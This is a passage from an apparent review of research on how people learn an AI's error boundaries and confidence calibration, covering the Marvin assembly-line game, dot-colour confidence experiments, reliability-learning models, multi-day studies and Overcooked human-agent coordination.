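The partial support for the last hypothesis means little. The test allowed a margin of 5 cents, but two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so the hypothesis could pass even if difficulty made no difference.

Bids fell as errors increased, consistent with earlier findings that people drop simple algorithms after small mistakes, but they fell surprisingly little. Under these rules, a tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 45 cents, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25 cents. Participants who had seen these success rates bid 27 and 21 cents. They may have doubted their own ability to write instructions, or disliked the risk of losing money.

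Easy errors did not matter more, possibly because participants noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams. They had a good chance to do so, since they saw ten attempts arranged by complexity, followed by a summary. They could then have bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, leaving the average bid unchanged. The difference in difficulty may also have been too small, since most people could draw a seven-box diagram, whereas most adults had failed the hard problems in the maths experiment.

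The errors also affected beliefs and bids differently. Participants who saw easy errors lowered their ratings of how useful AI is to them more than those who saw hard errors did (p = 0.04). In an unplanned analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people will accept an AI whose pattern of errors is unlike a person's if the pattern is clear enough. People readily use calculators, for example, which are far better than any person at arithmetic and useless at everything else.

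### Seeing the errors first or last

The effect of an AI's errors may depend on when people see them. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) compared people who saw an AI's strengths early with people who saw its weaknesses early. According to a survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), those who saw the strengths first relied on the AI too much and made significantly more mistakes. Those who saw the weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer mistakes, but underestimated the AI. Yet Kelly and colleagues note that people with a good first impression also predicted the AI's performance more accurately. These results are compatible because a person can know roughly how often an AI is right and still accept its answers when it is wrong.

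First impressions may matter more to people who know the subject. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, found that novices overestimated a system's accuracy regardless of when its errors appeared, probably because they could not spot the errors. Experts who saw errors early had low trust throughout, while those who first saw the system do well adjusted their trust more as they kept using it.

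Larger experiments have found much weaker effects. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, showed 359 people 40 blurred photographs, each with a box that an AI had supposedly drawn around a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The box was right 60% of the time in every group, but its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed the same for a third. All three groups placed the boxes about equally well and gave the AI almost identical ratings for accuracy and trust. Order had a clear effect only when the AI's box was wrong and the picture was difficult. In those cases, the boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the AI's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other groups.

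The task probably explains much of the difference from the 2021 study, in which participants chose which cases to look at and could not correct the AI. People who can see the face have little need to work out when the AI fails, and order had an effect only when the face was hard to find.

In a second experiment, 354 people did two sessions with what they believed was an AI that had been updated in between. In the first session, the AI was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. In the second, it was right 60% of the time for everyone, and all three groups agreed with it about equally. Pesenti and colleagues think people may have reset their expectations after the update. But the experiment had no group that continued without an update, so people may have judged each picture by eye instead.

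## Which error patterns can people learn from experience?

In the blurred-photograph experiments, people could often find the face themselves, so knowing when the AI was wrong mattered little. Bansal and colleagues used an assembly-line game to find out which error patterns people can learn. Workers in the game can earn money only by learning which recommendations to refuse from an AI called Marvin.

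The games ran on CAJA, an open-source platform that lets an experimenter set how many features each object has, how often the AI errs and how much a mistake costs. Each condition had 25 workers, who earned an average of $20 an hour. They played 100 rounds and saw the result and their earnings after each choice.

### When accepting pays

The threshold of 0.8 in Marvin's game is one case of a general rule. If a right recommendation earns G, a wrong one loses L and overriding earns nothing, a person should accept when

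pG > (1 − p)L, that is, when p > L / (G + L).

With G = 4 and L = 16, the threshold is 16/20 = 0.8. If a wrong recommendation cost only 4 cents, the threshold would be 0.5.

The rule applies separately to each kind of object, so for each kind a worker only needs to know whether Marvin's chance of being right is above 0.8.

### How one worker found the rule

Bansal and colleagues followed one worker in detail. The objects in her game had three visible features, and Marvin, the AI, was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. Early on, she accepted its recommendation for a small red circle and lost money, so she began to override it on small red circles. A fuller version of the chart in Bansal's *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021) labels her next stage as learning to override red circles.

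She then lost several times by accepting Marvin's recommendations for small blue circles. She learned to override those too, but later accepted one for a small red circle and lost again. After that she overrode Marvin on all small circles and played perfectly. She made most of her wrong decisions before round 45.

Her rules were wrong in different ways. "Small red circles" is an over-fitted mental model because it misses some of the cases on which the AI fails, here the small blue circles. An over-generalised model, such as "all small shapes", includes cases that the AI gets right, here the small squares. "Red circles" has both faults, because it includes the large red circles, which Marvin got right, and misses the small blue ones. Bansal and colleagues note that a model can have both faults when someone generalises too early from the wrong feature.

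Players probably notice an over-fitted model sooner than an over-generalised one. An over-fitted model leads them to accept wrong recommendations, each of which costs them 16 cents. With an over-generalised model, they press the "compute" button more often than they need to, but see no loss. They would have to compare Marvin's recommendation with the button's answer to find out that Marvin had been right. The payoffs therefore give them little reason to become less cautious.

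The researchers inferred the worker's stages from her choices because nobody asked her what she thought. Someone who has learned two separate exceptions, for small red circles and small blue ones, makes the same choices as someone who has learned the single rule. Her late mistake suggests that she had learned separate exceptions and had forgotten the older one or thought it no longer applied.

Bansal and colleagues measured how well workers played by calculating each worker's regret, which is the reward an ideal player who knew Marvin's error boundary would have earned in a round, minus the worker's reward. Accepting a wrong recommendation gives a regret of 16 cents, and overriding a correct one gives 4 cents. Average regret fell over the rounds, and Bansal and colleagues report that it reached zero for most workers.

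### Simple rules and extra features

An error boundary is parsimonious if it can be described briefly. Bansal and colleagues describe boundaries as lists of feature combinations. For example, an AI that predicts which patients will return to hospital might fail on "old and high blood pressure, or young and low blood pressure". This boundary has two conjunctions (the combinations joined by "or"), each with two literals (the features joined by "and"). A boundary with only one of these conjunctions would be more parsimonious.

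For some workers, Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, and for others it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Colour may be more noticeable than shape, so the researchers gave different workers equivalent combinations, such as blue circles instead of red squares. Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination than on two.

Bansal's charts include only the last 50 rounds, so they show how well people played after they had time to learn. They cover objects with two to seven visible features, a number the researchers call the task's dimensionality. Workers generally earned less when the objects had more features, even if the rule for Marvin's errors did not get longer.

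Extra features make learning harder because they increase the number of possible rules. Suppose each feature has two values, such as red and blue. With three features, there are 12 possible rules that combine two of them. With seven features, there are 84. After seeing Marvin fail on a small red circle, a worker in the three-feature game has three two-feature rules left to choose from: small and red, small and circular, or red and circular. With seven features, 21 are left. The worker must also consider rules with more or fewer parts, because they do not know that the rule has two.

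Surprisingly, for a given number of features, workers earned more when the rule's single combination had more parts, even though a longer rule is less parsimonious. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. If Marvin fails only on small red circles, a worker who remembers that kind of object knows the whole boundary. If it fails on all small circles, a worker has to remember both colours or realise that colour does not matter.

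The number of kinds of object on which Marvin fails could explain all of these results. With n two-valued features and one combination of k parts, Marvin fails on 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ kinds. The worker who learned about small circles had three features and a two-part combination, so Marvin failed on two kinds of object. With seven features and the same combination, it would fail on 32. The number rises with more features and falls with more parts, and a second combination adds more kinds to remember. Bansal and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it suits a game in which the same few objects keep reappearing. Photographs and patients rarely repeat exactly, so a person who only remembers individual failures would learn much less from them.

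### Errors without a clean rule

In the games described so far, Marvin always failed on certain objects and never on others. Bansal and colleagues call this kind of error boundary non-stochastic. A boundary is stochastic if no rule fully separates the AI's errors from its successes. For example, an AI may be wrong about 90% of young patients with low blood pressure and right about the other 10%.

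Real boundaries can be stochastic for several reasons. A developer may have chosen a simpler model that gets some borderline cases wrong. The outcome may be partly random, or depend on something nobody recorded. Or the AI may use features the person cannot see, so its errors look random to the person even if they follow a rule.

The researchers tested the effect of stochasticity by choosing a failure region, such as small circles, and varying Marvin's chance of error outside and inside it. In the (0, 1) condition, Marvin never failed outside the region and always failed inside it. In (0, 0.85) and (0, 0.7), it still never failed outside, but failed inside 85% and 70% of the time, respectively. In (0.15, 0.85), it failed 15% of the time outside and 85% inside.

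In the three conditions where Marvin failed only inside the region, the share of workers who chose correctly rose over the rounds, and the trend reached 100%. In the (0.15, 0.85) condition, the share stayed close to 50%, and the trend was almost flat. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to learn a boundary with errors on both sides.

Workers also had much less reason to learn in this condition. Outside the failure region, accepting earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents every time in the other conditions. The table compares the incentives, using averages calculated here from Bansal and colleagues' payoffs. Its last two columns assume that a fifth of the objects fall in the failure region.

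| Chance of error (outside, inside) | Accepting outside | Accepting inside | Worker who knows the region | Best worker who treats all objects alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 4 cents | −16 cents | 3.2 cents | 0 cents |
| (0, 0.85) | 4 cents | −13 cents | 3.2 cents | 0.6 cents |
| (0, 0.7) | 4 cents | −10 cents | 3.2 cents | 1.2 cents |
| (0.15, 0.85) | 1 cent | −13 cents | 0.8 cents | 0 cents |

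On these figures, finding the region is worth 3.2 cents a round when Marvin's errors follow a clean rule, but only 0.8 cents when they occur on both sides. Over 100 rounds, a worker who played perfectly from the start would earn 80 cents in the last condition and $3.20 in the others. A worker who pressed "compute" every time would earn nothing but could not lose money.

Workers also have a harder time seeing that accepting pays outside the region. A worker who accepts ten recommendations there has an 80% chance of losing 16 cents at least once. After such a loss, the worker might reasonably conclude that Marvin is unreliable on those objects too, and would need many more rounds to find out that accepting still pays slightly.

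The flat curve has at least two explanations. Workers may not have found the region, or they may have found it but still hesitated to accept recommendations outside it because they had so little to gain. A share of about 50% is consistent with both. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking workers to forecast whether Marvin would be right, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues did with the vision model Vicki. They could also do so by raising the reward for a right recommendation in the last condition until accepting outside the region paid 4 cents on average, as it does in the others.

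Bansal's dissertation also describes experiments on the same platform in which errors on both sides lowered team scores much more than errors on one side did. This doesn't settle whether two-sided errors are harder to learn, because with these payoffs scores would fall even if everyone knew the region perfectly. A more useful finding from those experiments is that workers with wrong or unsure mental models had the lowest scores.

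Bansal and colleagues also conclude that stochasticity made learning harder when the errors were all on one side. They point to the (0, 0.7) condition, which had more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the workers trusted it. But if the chart scores workers against how each round turned out, some of this apparent distrust is good play. Marvin was always right outside the region and right 30% of the time inside it. A worker who knew the region exactly would still override every recommendation inside it, because accepting there loses an average of 10 cents, and 30% of those overrides would look like mistakes in hindsight.

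### The workers who were left out

The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who click through paid tasks without trying, which left about 19 of the 25 workers in each condition. Such spam is a real problem on Mechanical Turk, but an honest worker who failed to learn Marvin's errors would also score low. If 19 of 25 workers found the rule and six never did, the published curve would climb to 100%, even though only 76% of workers had learned it.

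The rising curves therefore show that people *can* learn a clean boundary, but they are weaker evidence of how many do. The flat curve in the last condition is more convincing because it stayed flat even without the lowest scorers. The comparisons between simple and complicated boundaries are also less affected by the removals, because the researchers removed the same share of workers from every condition. However, they may have removed more honest workers where the boundary was hard.

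Other ways of excluding careless participants do not depend on the result. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an experiment with 420 students, excluded people who failed attention checks, looked up answers elsewhere or responded in less than five seconds on average. These criteria keep participants who try hard but learn nothing in the data.

### Is a predictable AI better than an accurate one?

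Bansal and colleagues advise developers to keep an AI system's error boundaries simple, minimize randomness in its errors, drop features that add little accuracy, and avoid updates that introduce errors where users have learned to trust the system. They argue that a small loss of accuracy is often worth accepting if it makes errors easier to predict.

The game's payoffs show how large this effect could be. If an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person can see, the person can only accept everything or override everything. Accepting everything earns an average of 20a − 16 cents a round, where a is the probability that the AI is right. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a person who knows its error boundary perfectly earns an average of 3.2 cents a round. An AI with unpredictable errors would have to be right 96% of the time for the person to earn as much.

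But the user first has to learn the boundary, and that costs money. If a worker wrongly accepts ten recommendations while learning, earnings over 100 rounds fall from $3.20 to $1.60, and an unpredictable AI that is right 88% of the time would do as well. Predictability therefore helps most when people use the same AI for a long time. It also helps more when mistakes are expensive. If accepting a wrong recommendation lost only as much as accepting a right one earned, an unpredictable AI would need to be right only 90% of the time to match the predictable AI that is right 80% of the time, even if the user knew the boundary perfectly.

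Developers may not be able to make an AI's error boundary both simple and consistent. Bansal and colleagues warn that simplifying the boundary can make it more stochastic, since a short description may leave out some of the errors. They suggest that a tool that records and summarises the AI's errors as people work might help them cope with a more complicated boundary.

### Real models and real tasks

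Few real AI systems have an error boundary as neat as "small circles". The hint-giving agent WordBot resembled Marvin's hardest condition because it gave some bad hints about both food and places, but more often about places. Its players did not learn this difference, and the Marvin results suggest that more rounds might not have helped them much.

By contrast, the workers in the Vicki study saw habits that a person could describe in a sentence, and feedback made their predictions much better. This fits the idea that people learn simple patterns more easily, but the comparison is loose because these workers did not have to decide when to rely on the model.

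People who work with real models can often judge the answer as well as the AI. In another experiment in his dissertation, Bansal had people classify the mood of beer reviews and answer questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. In both tasks, the AI got some questions wrong that most people found easy when working alone. People can override the AI on those questions without knowing anything about its habits, so good results in jobs like these are weak evidence that they have learned where it fails. The Marvin game tests this learning more strictly than most jobs do.

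Few studies have compared error patterns in real models. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper on mental models and team performance in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little earlier work had compared different patterns of AI error. Anthis and colleagues did not test whether their participants had learned which diagrams the AI failed on, and they leave the question of how easily people learn such uneven patterns to future work.

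Experiments with more natural tasks also tend to have fewer rounds and simpler questions about people's beliefs. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people used AI answers in three areas: grammar, travel and questions about pictures. They had ten rounds in each area. After each round they were told whether the AI had been right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. These ratings can track a person's general opinion of the AI, but they can't show whether the person has noticed that it fails on, say, one type of grammar question. Ten rounds would also give people little chance to notice, since the worker who found the rule about small circles was still making mistakes after 40.

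## How fast do people learn, and where do they stop improving?

Most workers in the Marvin game stopped losing money to avoidable mistakes within 100 rounds, but the rule they had to find was simple and they saw many errors. A learning curve, which plots performance or understanding against rounds or sessions, shows how quickly people reach that point and whether they level off before it. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), a flat stretch in the curve may appear while someone learning a complex skill searches for a better method, or it may only come from averaging people whose curves differ.

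### Learning what an AI's confidence means

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and the scores are often too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn from experience what these scores really mean. Each of their 200 online participants completed 50 rounds in about nine minutes.

In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. The AI then named one colour as having the most dots and gave its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right, immediately learned the answer, and earned one cent for each correct judgement. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time, so always believing it or never believing it scored 50%.

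The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four patterns of AI confidence. The table shows the AI's typical confidence in its right and wrong answers, converted here from the researchers' settings, and the share of rounds in which participants judged the AI correctly.

| Pattern | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
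| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

In every pattern, the AI's confidence scores for right and wrong answers overlapped so little that someone who knew the pattern could judge 97% of answers correctly. The best rule was to believe the overconfident AI when its confidence was above about 75%, and the underconfident AI when it was above about 25%. With the reversed AI, participants had to believe low-confidence answers and doubt high-confidence ones.

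Accuracy rose by 24 to 32 points in all four groups. The reversed group gained 27 points but started below chance.

The low early score in the standard group is surprising, because participants could have done almost perfectly by taking the AI's confidence at face value. In the first ten rounds, they believed 48% of the AI's wrong answers, most of which came with low confidence. They seem to have started out generally willing to believe the AI, and its confidence score only partly changed that. By the last ten rounds, they believed 18% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones.

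After 50 rounds, the three more successful groups were still about ten points short of the 97% ideal. The experiment ended there, so it's unclear whether they would have kept improving.

### How one outcome changes a belief

Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model of how people turn the AI's confidence c into a perceived accuracy v, which is the chance they give the AI of being right. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Log-odds are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. Perceived accuracy follows a straight line on this scale:

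log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, regardless of its confidence, and w is their sensitivity to the confidence score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the score at face value. Someone with w = 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative w believes the AI less when its confidence is higher.

After each round, the person compares what happened with what they expected. If g is 1 when the AI was right and 0 when it was wrong, the prediction error is δ = g − v. The person then changes both beliefs in proportion to that error:

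new b = b + α × δ

new w = w + α × δ × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rate α sets how far each outcome moves a belief. This way of learning from surprise comes from research on Pavlovian conditioning. Li and Steyvers estimated separate rates for b and w, and for rounds when the AI was right and rounds when it was wrong.

On average, participants began with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they thought an AI reporting 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. They thought it was more likely wrong than right only when its confidence fell below about 30%.

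Suppose someone with these beliefs sees the AI give an answer with 90% confidence. The log-odds of 90% are 2.197, so the right-hand side of the formula is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.197 = 2.116, which corresponds to a perceived accuracy of 0.89. The AI turns out to be wrong, so δ is about −0.89. With a learning rate of 0.18, chosen only for illustration, b falls from 0.60 to 0.44 and w falls from 0.69 to 0.34. The next time the AI reports 90% confidence, the person thinks it has about a 0.765 chance of being right.

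If the answer had been right, the prediction error would have been only about 0.11, so both beliefs would have moved about an eighth as far, in the other direction.

The same mistake also changes what the person expects at other confidence levels. Because w has fallen, perceived accuracy at 10% confidence rises from 0.29 to 0.43. This change helps the person if the AI's confidence is reversed but misleads them if the AI is merely overconfident, and they need more rounds to tell which is the case.

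By round 50, average sensitivity had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in the standard, overconfident and underconfident groups. Baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident one. These averages imply that people now believed the overconfident AI once its confidence reached about 66%, up from 30% at the start and closer to the ideal of 75%. With the underconfident AI, this threshold moved only from 30% to 29%, but it was already close to the ideal of 25%. That group improved mainly by responding more sharply to differences in confidence.

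The estimated learning rates also depended on whether the AI was right. With the overconfident AI, participants changed their baseline trust faster after wrong answers (a rate of 0.46) than after right ones (0.29). They changed their sensitivity to confidence almost entirely after right answers (0.55, versus 0.05 after wrong ones). With the underconfident AI, both differences were reversed. Li and Steyvers conclude that people give more weight to the outcomes that are most informative about the AI. The rates fit that conclusion, since the overconfident AI's wrong answers typically came at around 50% confidence, where the log-odds are close to zero and an outcome gives little information for adjusting sensitivity to confidence.

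The model matched participants' individual decisions 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a good fit for a simple rule, but Li and Steyvers don't report a comparison with rival models. A participant who just looked for a cut-off, such as "believe it above 70%", might produce similar data without tracking anything like b and w.

### Two groups behind one average

Few people in the reversed group scored close to the group's final score of 69%. Li and Steyvers classed anyone who judged 60% or fewer of the answers correctly in the last 20 rounds as a non-learner. In the reversed group, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

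If the non-learners scored about 50%, as people who ignore the AI's confidence would, the remaining 56% must have averaged about 84% to produce the overall figure, nearly as high as the other three groups. The true share of non-learners may be slightly higher than 44%, because someone who guesses at random has a 13% chance of getting at least 13 of 20 judgements right and being counted as a learner.

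The model's estimates show the same split. Average sensitivity in the reversed group fell to −1.2, but it was −2.15 for learners and 0.01 for non-learners. Since both had begun with a positive sensitivity, the non-learners seem to have stopped treating high confidence as a good sign without coming to treat it as a bad one. Li and Steyvers describe them as resistant to changing their initial beliefs, which may be too strong, since they may have been partway through learning the reversal.

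Li and Steyvers attribute the difference between learners and non-learners to their learning rates. After a wrong answer, the rate for sensitivity was 0.50 among learners and 0.015 among non-learners. After a right answer, the rates were 0.14 and 0.04. However, the researchers sorted people by how well they did at the end, so the learners were bound to show faster learning. The rates therefore don't explain why only some people found the reversal.

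### Keeping track of overall accuracy

In the dot experiment, the relationship between confidence and accuracy never changed, but an AI's reliability can shift during use, for example when bad weather affects its sensors. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed three earlier experiments in which 240 students classified ships on a map with advice from an automated system. After each of up to 160 decisions, the students learned whether the system had been right and estimated the chance that its next answer would be correct. In most conditions, the system's reliability changed during the task without warning.

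The students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. They also depended heavily on the latest outcome. Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each student's estimates, seven of learning and one in which the student learned nothing. The simplest rule based on surprise was

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate),

where the outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model that did best overall used this rule twice, with a slow learning rate and a fast one. It assumes that people normally go by the slow estimate but switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than some threshold.

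The average slow learning rates were between 0.01 and 0.04, and the fast rates between 0.11 and 0.44. At a rate of 0.03, a person needs 23 decisions to close half the gap between their estimate and the AI's true reliability, and at 0.01 they need 69. In two of the experiments, the reliability could change again after 40 decisions, so someone relying on the slow estimate would still be catching up.

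A fast learning rate closes the gap between a person's estimate and the AI's true accuracy sooner, but the estimate never settles. If an AI is steadily right 75% of the time, a person who learns at a rate of 0.4 will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, because each outcome moves the estimate so far. At a rate of 0.03, the typical error is about 5 points once the person has caught up. Keeping both a fast and a slow estimate is a reasonable compromise, although it still leaves a person's beliefs short of the truth after many rounds.

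The students did not all learn in the same way. For 83% of them, one model clearly fitted better than the others. Among these students, the model with no learning fitted best for 7% to 47%, depending on the condition. Strickland and colleagues suggest that some students may not have tried to learn. But in the condition with the 47%, the researchers had told students that the system was 90% reliable, which was true for all but 40 decisions, when its reliability dropped to 70%. A student who never changed their estimate would have been right for three-quarters of that session.

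The system's errors were unrelated to the features of the ships, so these students could learn how often it failed but not on which kinds of ships. Strickland and colleagues suggest combining their learning models with Bansal and colleagues' work on error boundaries.

### Why rare failures slow learning

The dot experiment gave participants an unusually good chance to learn about an AI because each saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 rounds. In Marvin's game, a worker sees about 20 errors in 100 rounds if a fifth of the objects fall in the failure region and Marvin always fails there. People using a more accurate AI have far fewer errors to learn from.

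Suppose 2% of cases lie in a region where the AI fails half the time, and it never fails elsewhere. The chance of seeing a failure in one round is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the chance of seeing none in n rounds is 0.99ⁿ.

| Rounds played | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 300 | 5% |

After 50 rounds, 60% of players would not have seen the AI fail. This includes 36% of all players who would never have met a case from the region, and 24% who would have met at least one and seen the AI get every one right, which makes the region look safe.

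One failure is also not enough to locate the region, because a single error fits several possible rules, as it did in Marvin's game. A player would need about 2,500 rounds to see 25 failures, the number participants saw in the dot experiment.

A player who keeps only one estimate for the AI as a whole will soon forget the failure. If the estimate stands at 98% and the learning rate is 0.18, one failure lowers it to 80%, and ten successes in a row bring it back to 97%. That is close to the AI's overall accuracy of 99%, but the player has no warning when the next case from the region arrives.

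With Marvin's payoffs, this hardly matters, because accepting a recommendation inside the region loses an average of 6 cents and such cases come up only once in 50 rounds. If a wrong recommendation cost $16 instead of 16 cents, a player who always accepted would lose an average of 12 cents a round, while one who overrode the AI inside the region would earn 3.9 cents. Even then, 60% of players would finish a 50-round session without seeing a wrong recommendation.

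These figures are for players who learn the result of every round. Li and Steyvers note that learning would probably be harder if the answer came late or never.

### What happens over several days

People may use an AI at work for months, but a typical experiment lasts less than an hour. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session and measure the results immediately, so they can't show whether an effect lasts. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with artificial agents, finds that many studies neglect how teams develop over time.

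The studies that do last longer mostly ask people how much they trust the system.

| Study | Length | What the researchers followed |
|---|---|---|
| *X-ToM* | Several sessions, 8 people | Reliance on a system that explains itself |
| *Missing Pieces* | 7 days of use within 14 days, gig drivers | Trust in a scheduling tool |
| *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* | Three sessions, 12 teams | Trust in a supposed AI teammate |
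| Fer and colleagues | Several weeks, 53 people | Trust in an AI that helps with visual search |
| *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* | Training and four test sessions on separate days | Trust in an autonomous system |

In *X-ToM* (2019), participants relied more on each of the system's three inference processes as the sessions went on, but the increase became significant only after two and a half sessions for one process and four and a half for the other two. These numbers are very rough because they come from only eight people. The researchers had expected people to need more than one session to understand how the system reached its conclusions, but greater reliance does not prove that they came to understand it.

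In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people's trust in the teammate rose significantly from the first session to the second and again from the second to the third. By the end, they rated it about as highly as a human in the same role. The AI was simulated by a person secretly playing its part, a method known as "Wizard of Oz." The rising ratings may therefore reflect people getting used to the idea of an AI teammate more than learning a particular agent's habits.

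The other three studies, *Missing Pieces* (2024), *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) and *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (2026), also used people's own reports of trust. These reports can fail to reflect changes in the system. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), one group used automation that became more reliable from block to block, and another used automation that became less reliable. Trust ratings did not differ between the groups or change significantly across the blocks. The ship experiments had asked people to estimate the chance that the next answer would be right, and those estimates did follow the system's reliability. People may find this specific question easier to answer from experience than a general one about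 trust.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) ran a rare test of whether people still understand an agent the next day. Online participants studied two simulated robots that moved around small grids. One delivered packages and avoided mud, and the other could pick up a skateboard to travel more efficiently. Participants watched each robot, predicted its path in new grids and saw the correct path whenever they made a mistake. Of the 39 people who took a test right after the training, 30 returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second one.

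Narayan compared a group that only predicted the robots' paths with one that also explained its predictions and one that corrected examples of wrong paths. On average, the prediction-only group found fewer exact paths on the second test than on the first, while the other two found slightly more. Narayan takes this as a sign that explaining and correcting help people remember. However, the groups did not differ significantly in the number of exact paths (p = 0.59) or in the cost of the wrong paths (p = 0.23). Only 8 of the 13 people in the explaining group came back, so a few people could account for its improvement, especially if those who had struggled were less likely to return.

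The kind of robot mattered more than the kind of practice. On the first test, people predicted the delivery robot's choices much better than the skateboard robot's, which depended on closer trade-offs between costs. Narayan notes that earlier studies seemed to find a limit to how well people understand such subtle behaviour, even after several kinds of help.

Little else is known about how long such knowledge lasts. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) covers retention up to 90 days, but only in a simulation of people who check an AI's claims over three practice sessions. The retention results depend on parameters with no fixed values in the model, and the paper states that a simulation can't show whether people learn or forget in this way.

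No study seems to have kept one group of people with the same fixed agent for several days and repeatedly asked them to predict its errors. Such a study would be practical, because in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, 999 of the 1,107 people who started completed all five daily sessions of 20 to 35 minutes each.

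## How do players work around the habits of Overcooked agents?

Workers in the assembly-line game could override Marvin's decision when they expected it to be wrong, but Overcooked players cannot override the computer chef. If the chef always uses the same pot or always walks the same way round the kitchen, the human player can only compensate by changing their own play. This does not always require much understanding of the chef's habits, since a player who steps aside after every collision gets past the chef without predicting where it will go.

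### Self-play agents beside people

In the 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues, participants played one game of 400 time steps in each of the five kitchens. Some of the agents had trained by self-play. Others had trained in a group of three, where the training procedure repeatedly replaced the weakest agent with an altered copy of the best. The rest had trained with a model of a human player, a neural network that imitated recordings of people cooking together.

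The self-play and group-trained agents scored very well with copies of themselves and drastically worse with a simulated human. They also did worse with real people, though the gap was smaller. Carroll and colleagues plot these scores but don't give the numbers. As a rough guide to scale, the self-play agents that Gessler and colleagues trained lost more than half their score in the ring layout when paired with unfamiliar partners, though those partners were other agents rather than people.

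Carroll and colleagues also describe a habit in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has a separate room and both can reach two pots. The self-play agent used only the top pot, while people used both. While the person filled the bottom pot, the agent would stand waiting for them to deliver the soup from the top one. It had trained only with copies of itself, which would have come for the soup.

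The agents trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two, but they also had habits. In the ring, an agent carrying a plate to a finished soup took the shorter path even if a person stood in the way, but when it carried onions it tended to adapt to the person's route. A player could coordinate with it by looking at what it was holding, a rule about as simple as "small circles" in the Marvin game. Carroll and colleagues don't say whether any players noticed this pattern.

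One comparison suggests that people scored more by compensating for the self-play agents' habits. The human-trained agents had a larger advantage over the self-play agents when paired with the simulated human, which cannot learn, than with real people. Carroll and colleagues guess that real people worked out how to get the self-play agents to perform well. But the human-trained agents may also have lost part of their advantage because the model they trained with was much worse at predicting real people than at predicting the simulated human. If people were adapting, scores with the self-play agents should rise during a game, but Carroll and colleagues report only whole-game totals.

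In many games, the person hardly tried to cook and mostly watched the agent and got in its way, perhaps to find out where it would fail. Carroll and colleagues removed these games, along with some in which the person did nothing or the recording was too short, 41 in all. Removing them makes sense for measuring teamwork, but someone trying to learn an agent's habits might play the same way. With the uncooperative games put back, the human-trained agents' lead over the self-play agents no longer quite reached statistical significance (p = 0.06).

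### From self-play to varied partners

Researchers now use agents like these mainly as a baseline. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced a replacement called fictitious co-play. The researchers trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved a copy of each before it had learned anything, halfway, and at the end. They then trained a new agent with these 96 frozen copies as partners. The partners had settled on different conventions because they were trained separately, and they no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

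The new agent played better with a model of a human player when it had also trained with untrained and half-trained partners. Together, the agent and the model made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 when the researchers left those partners out of the agent's training.

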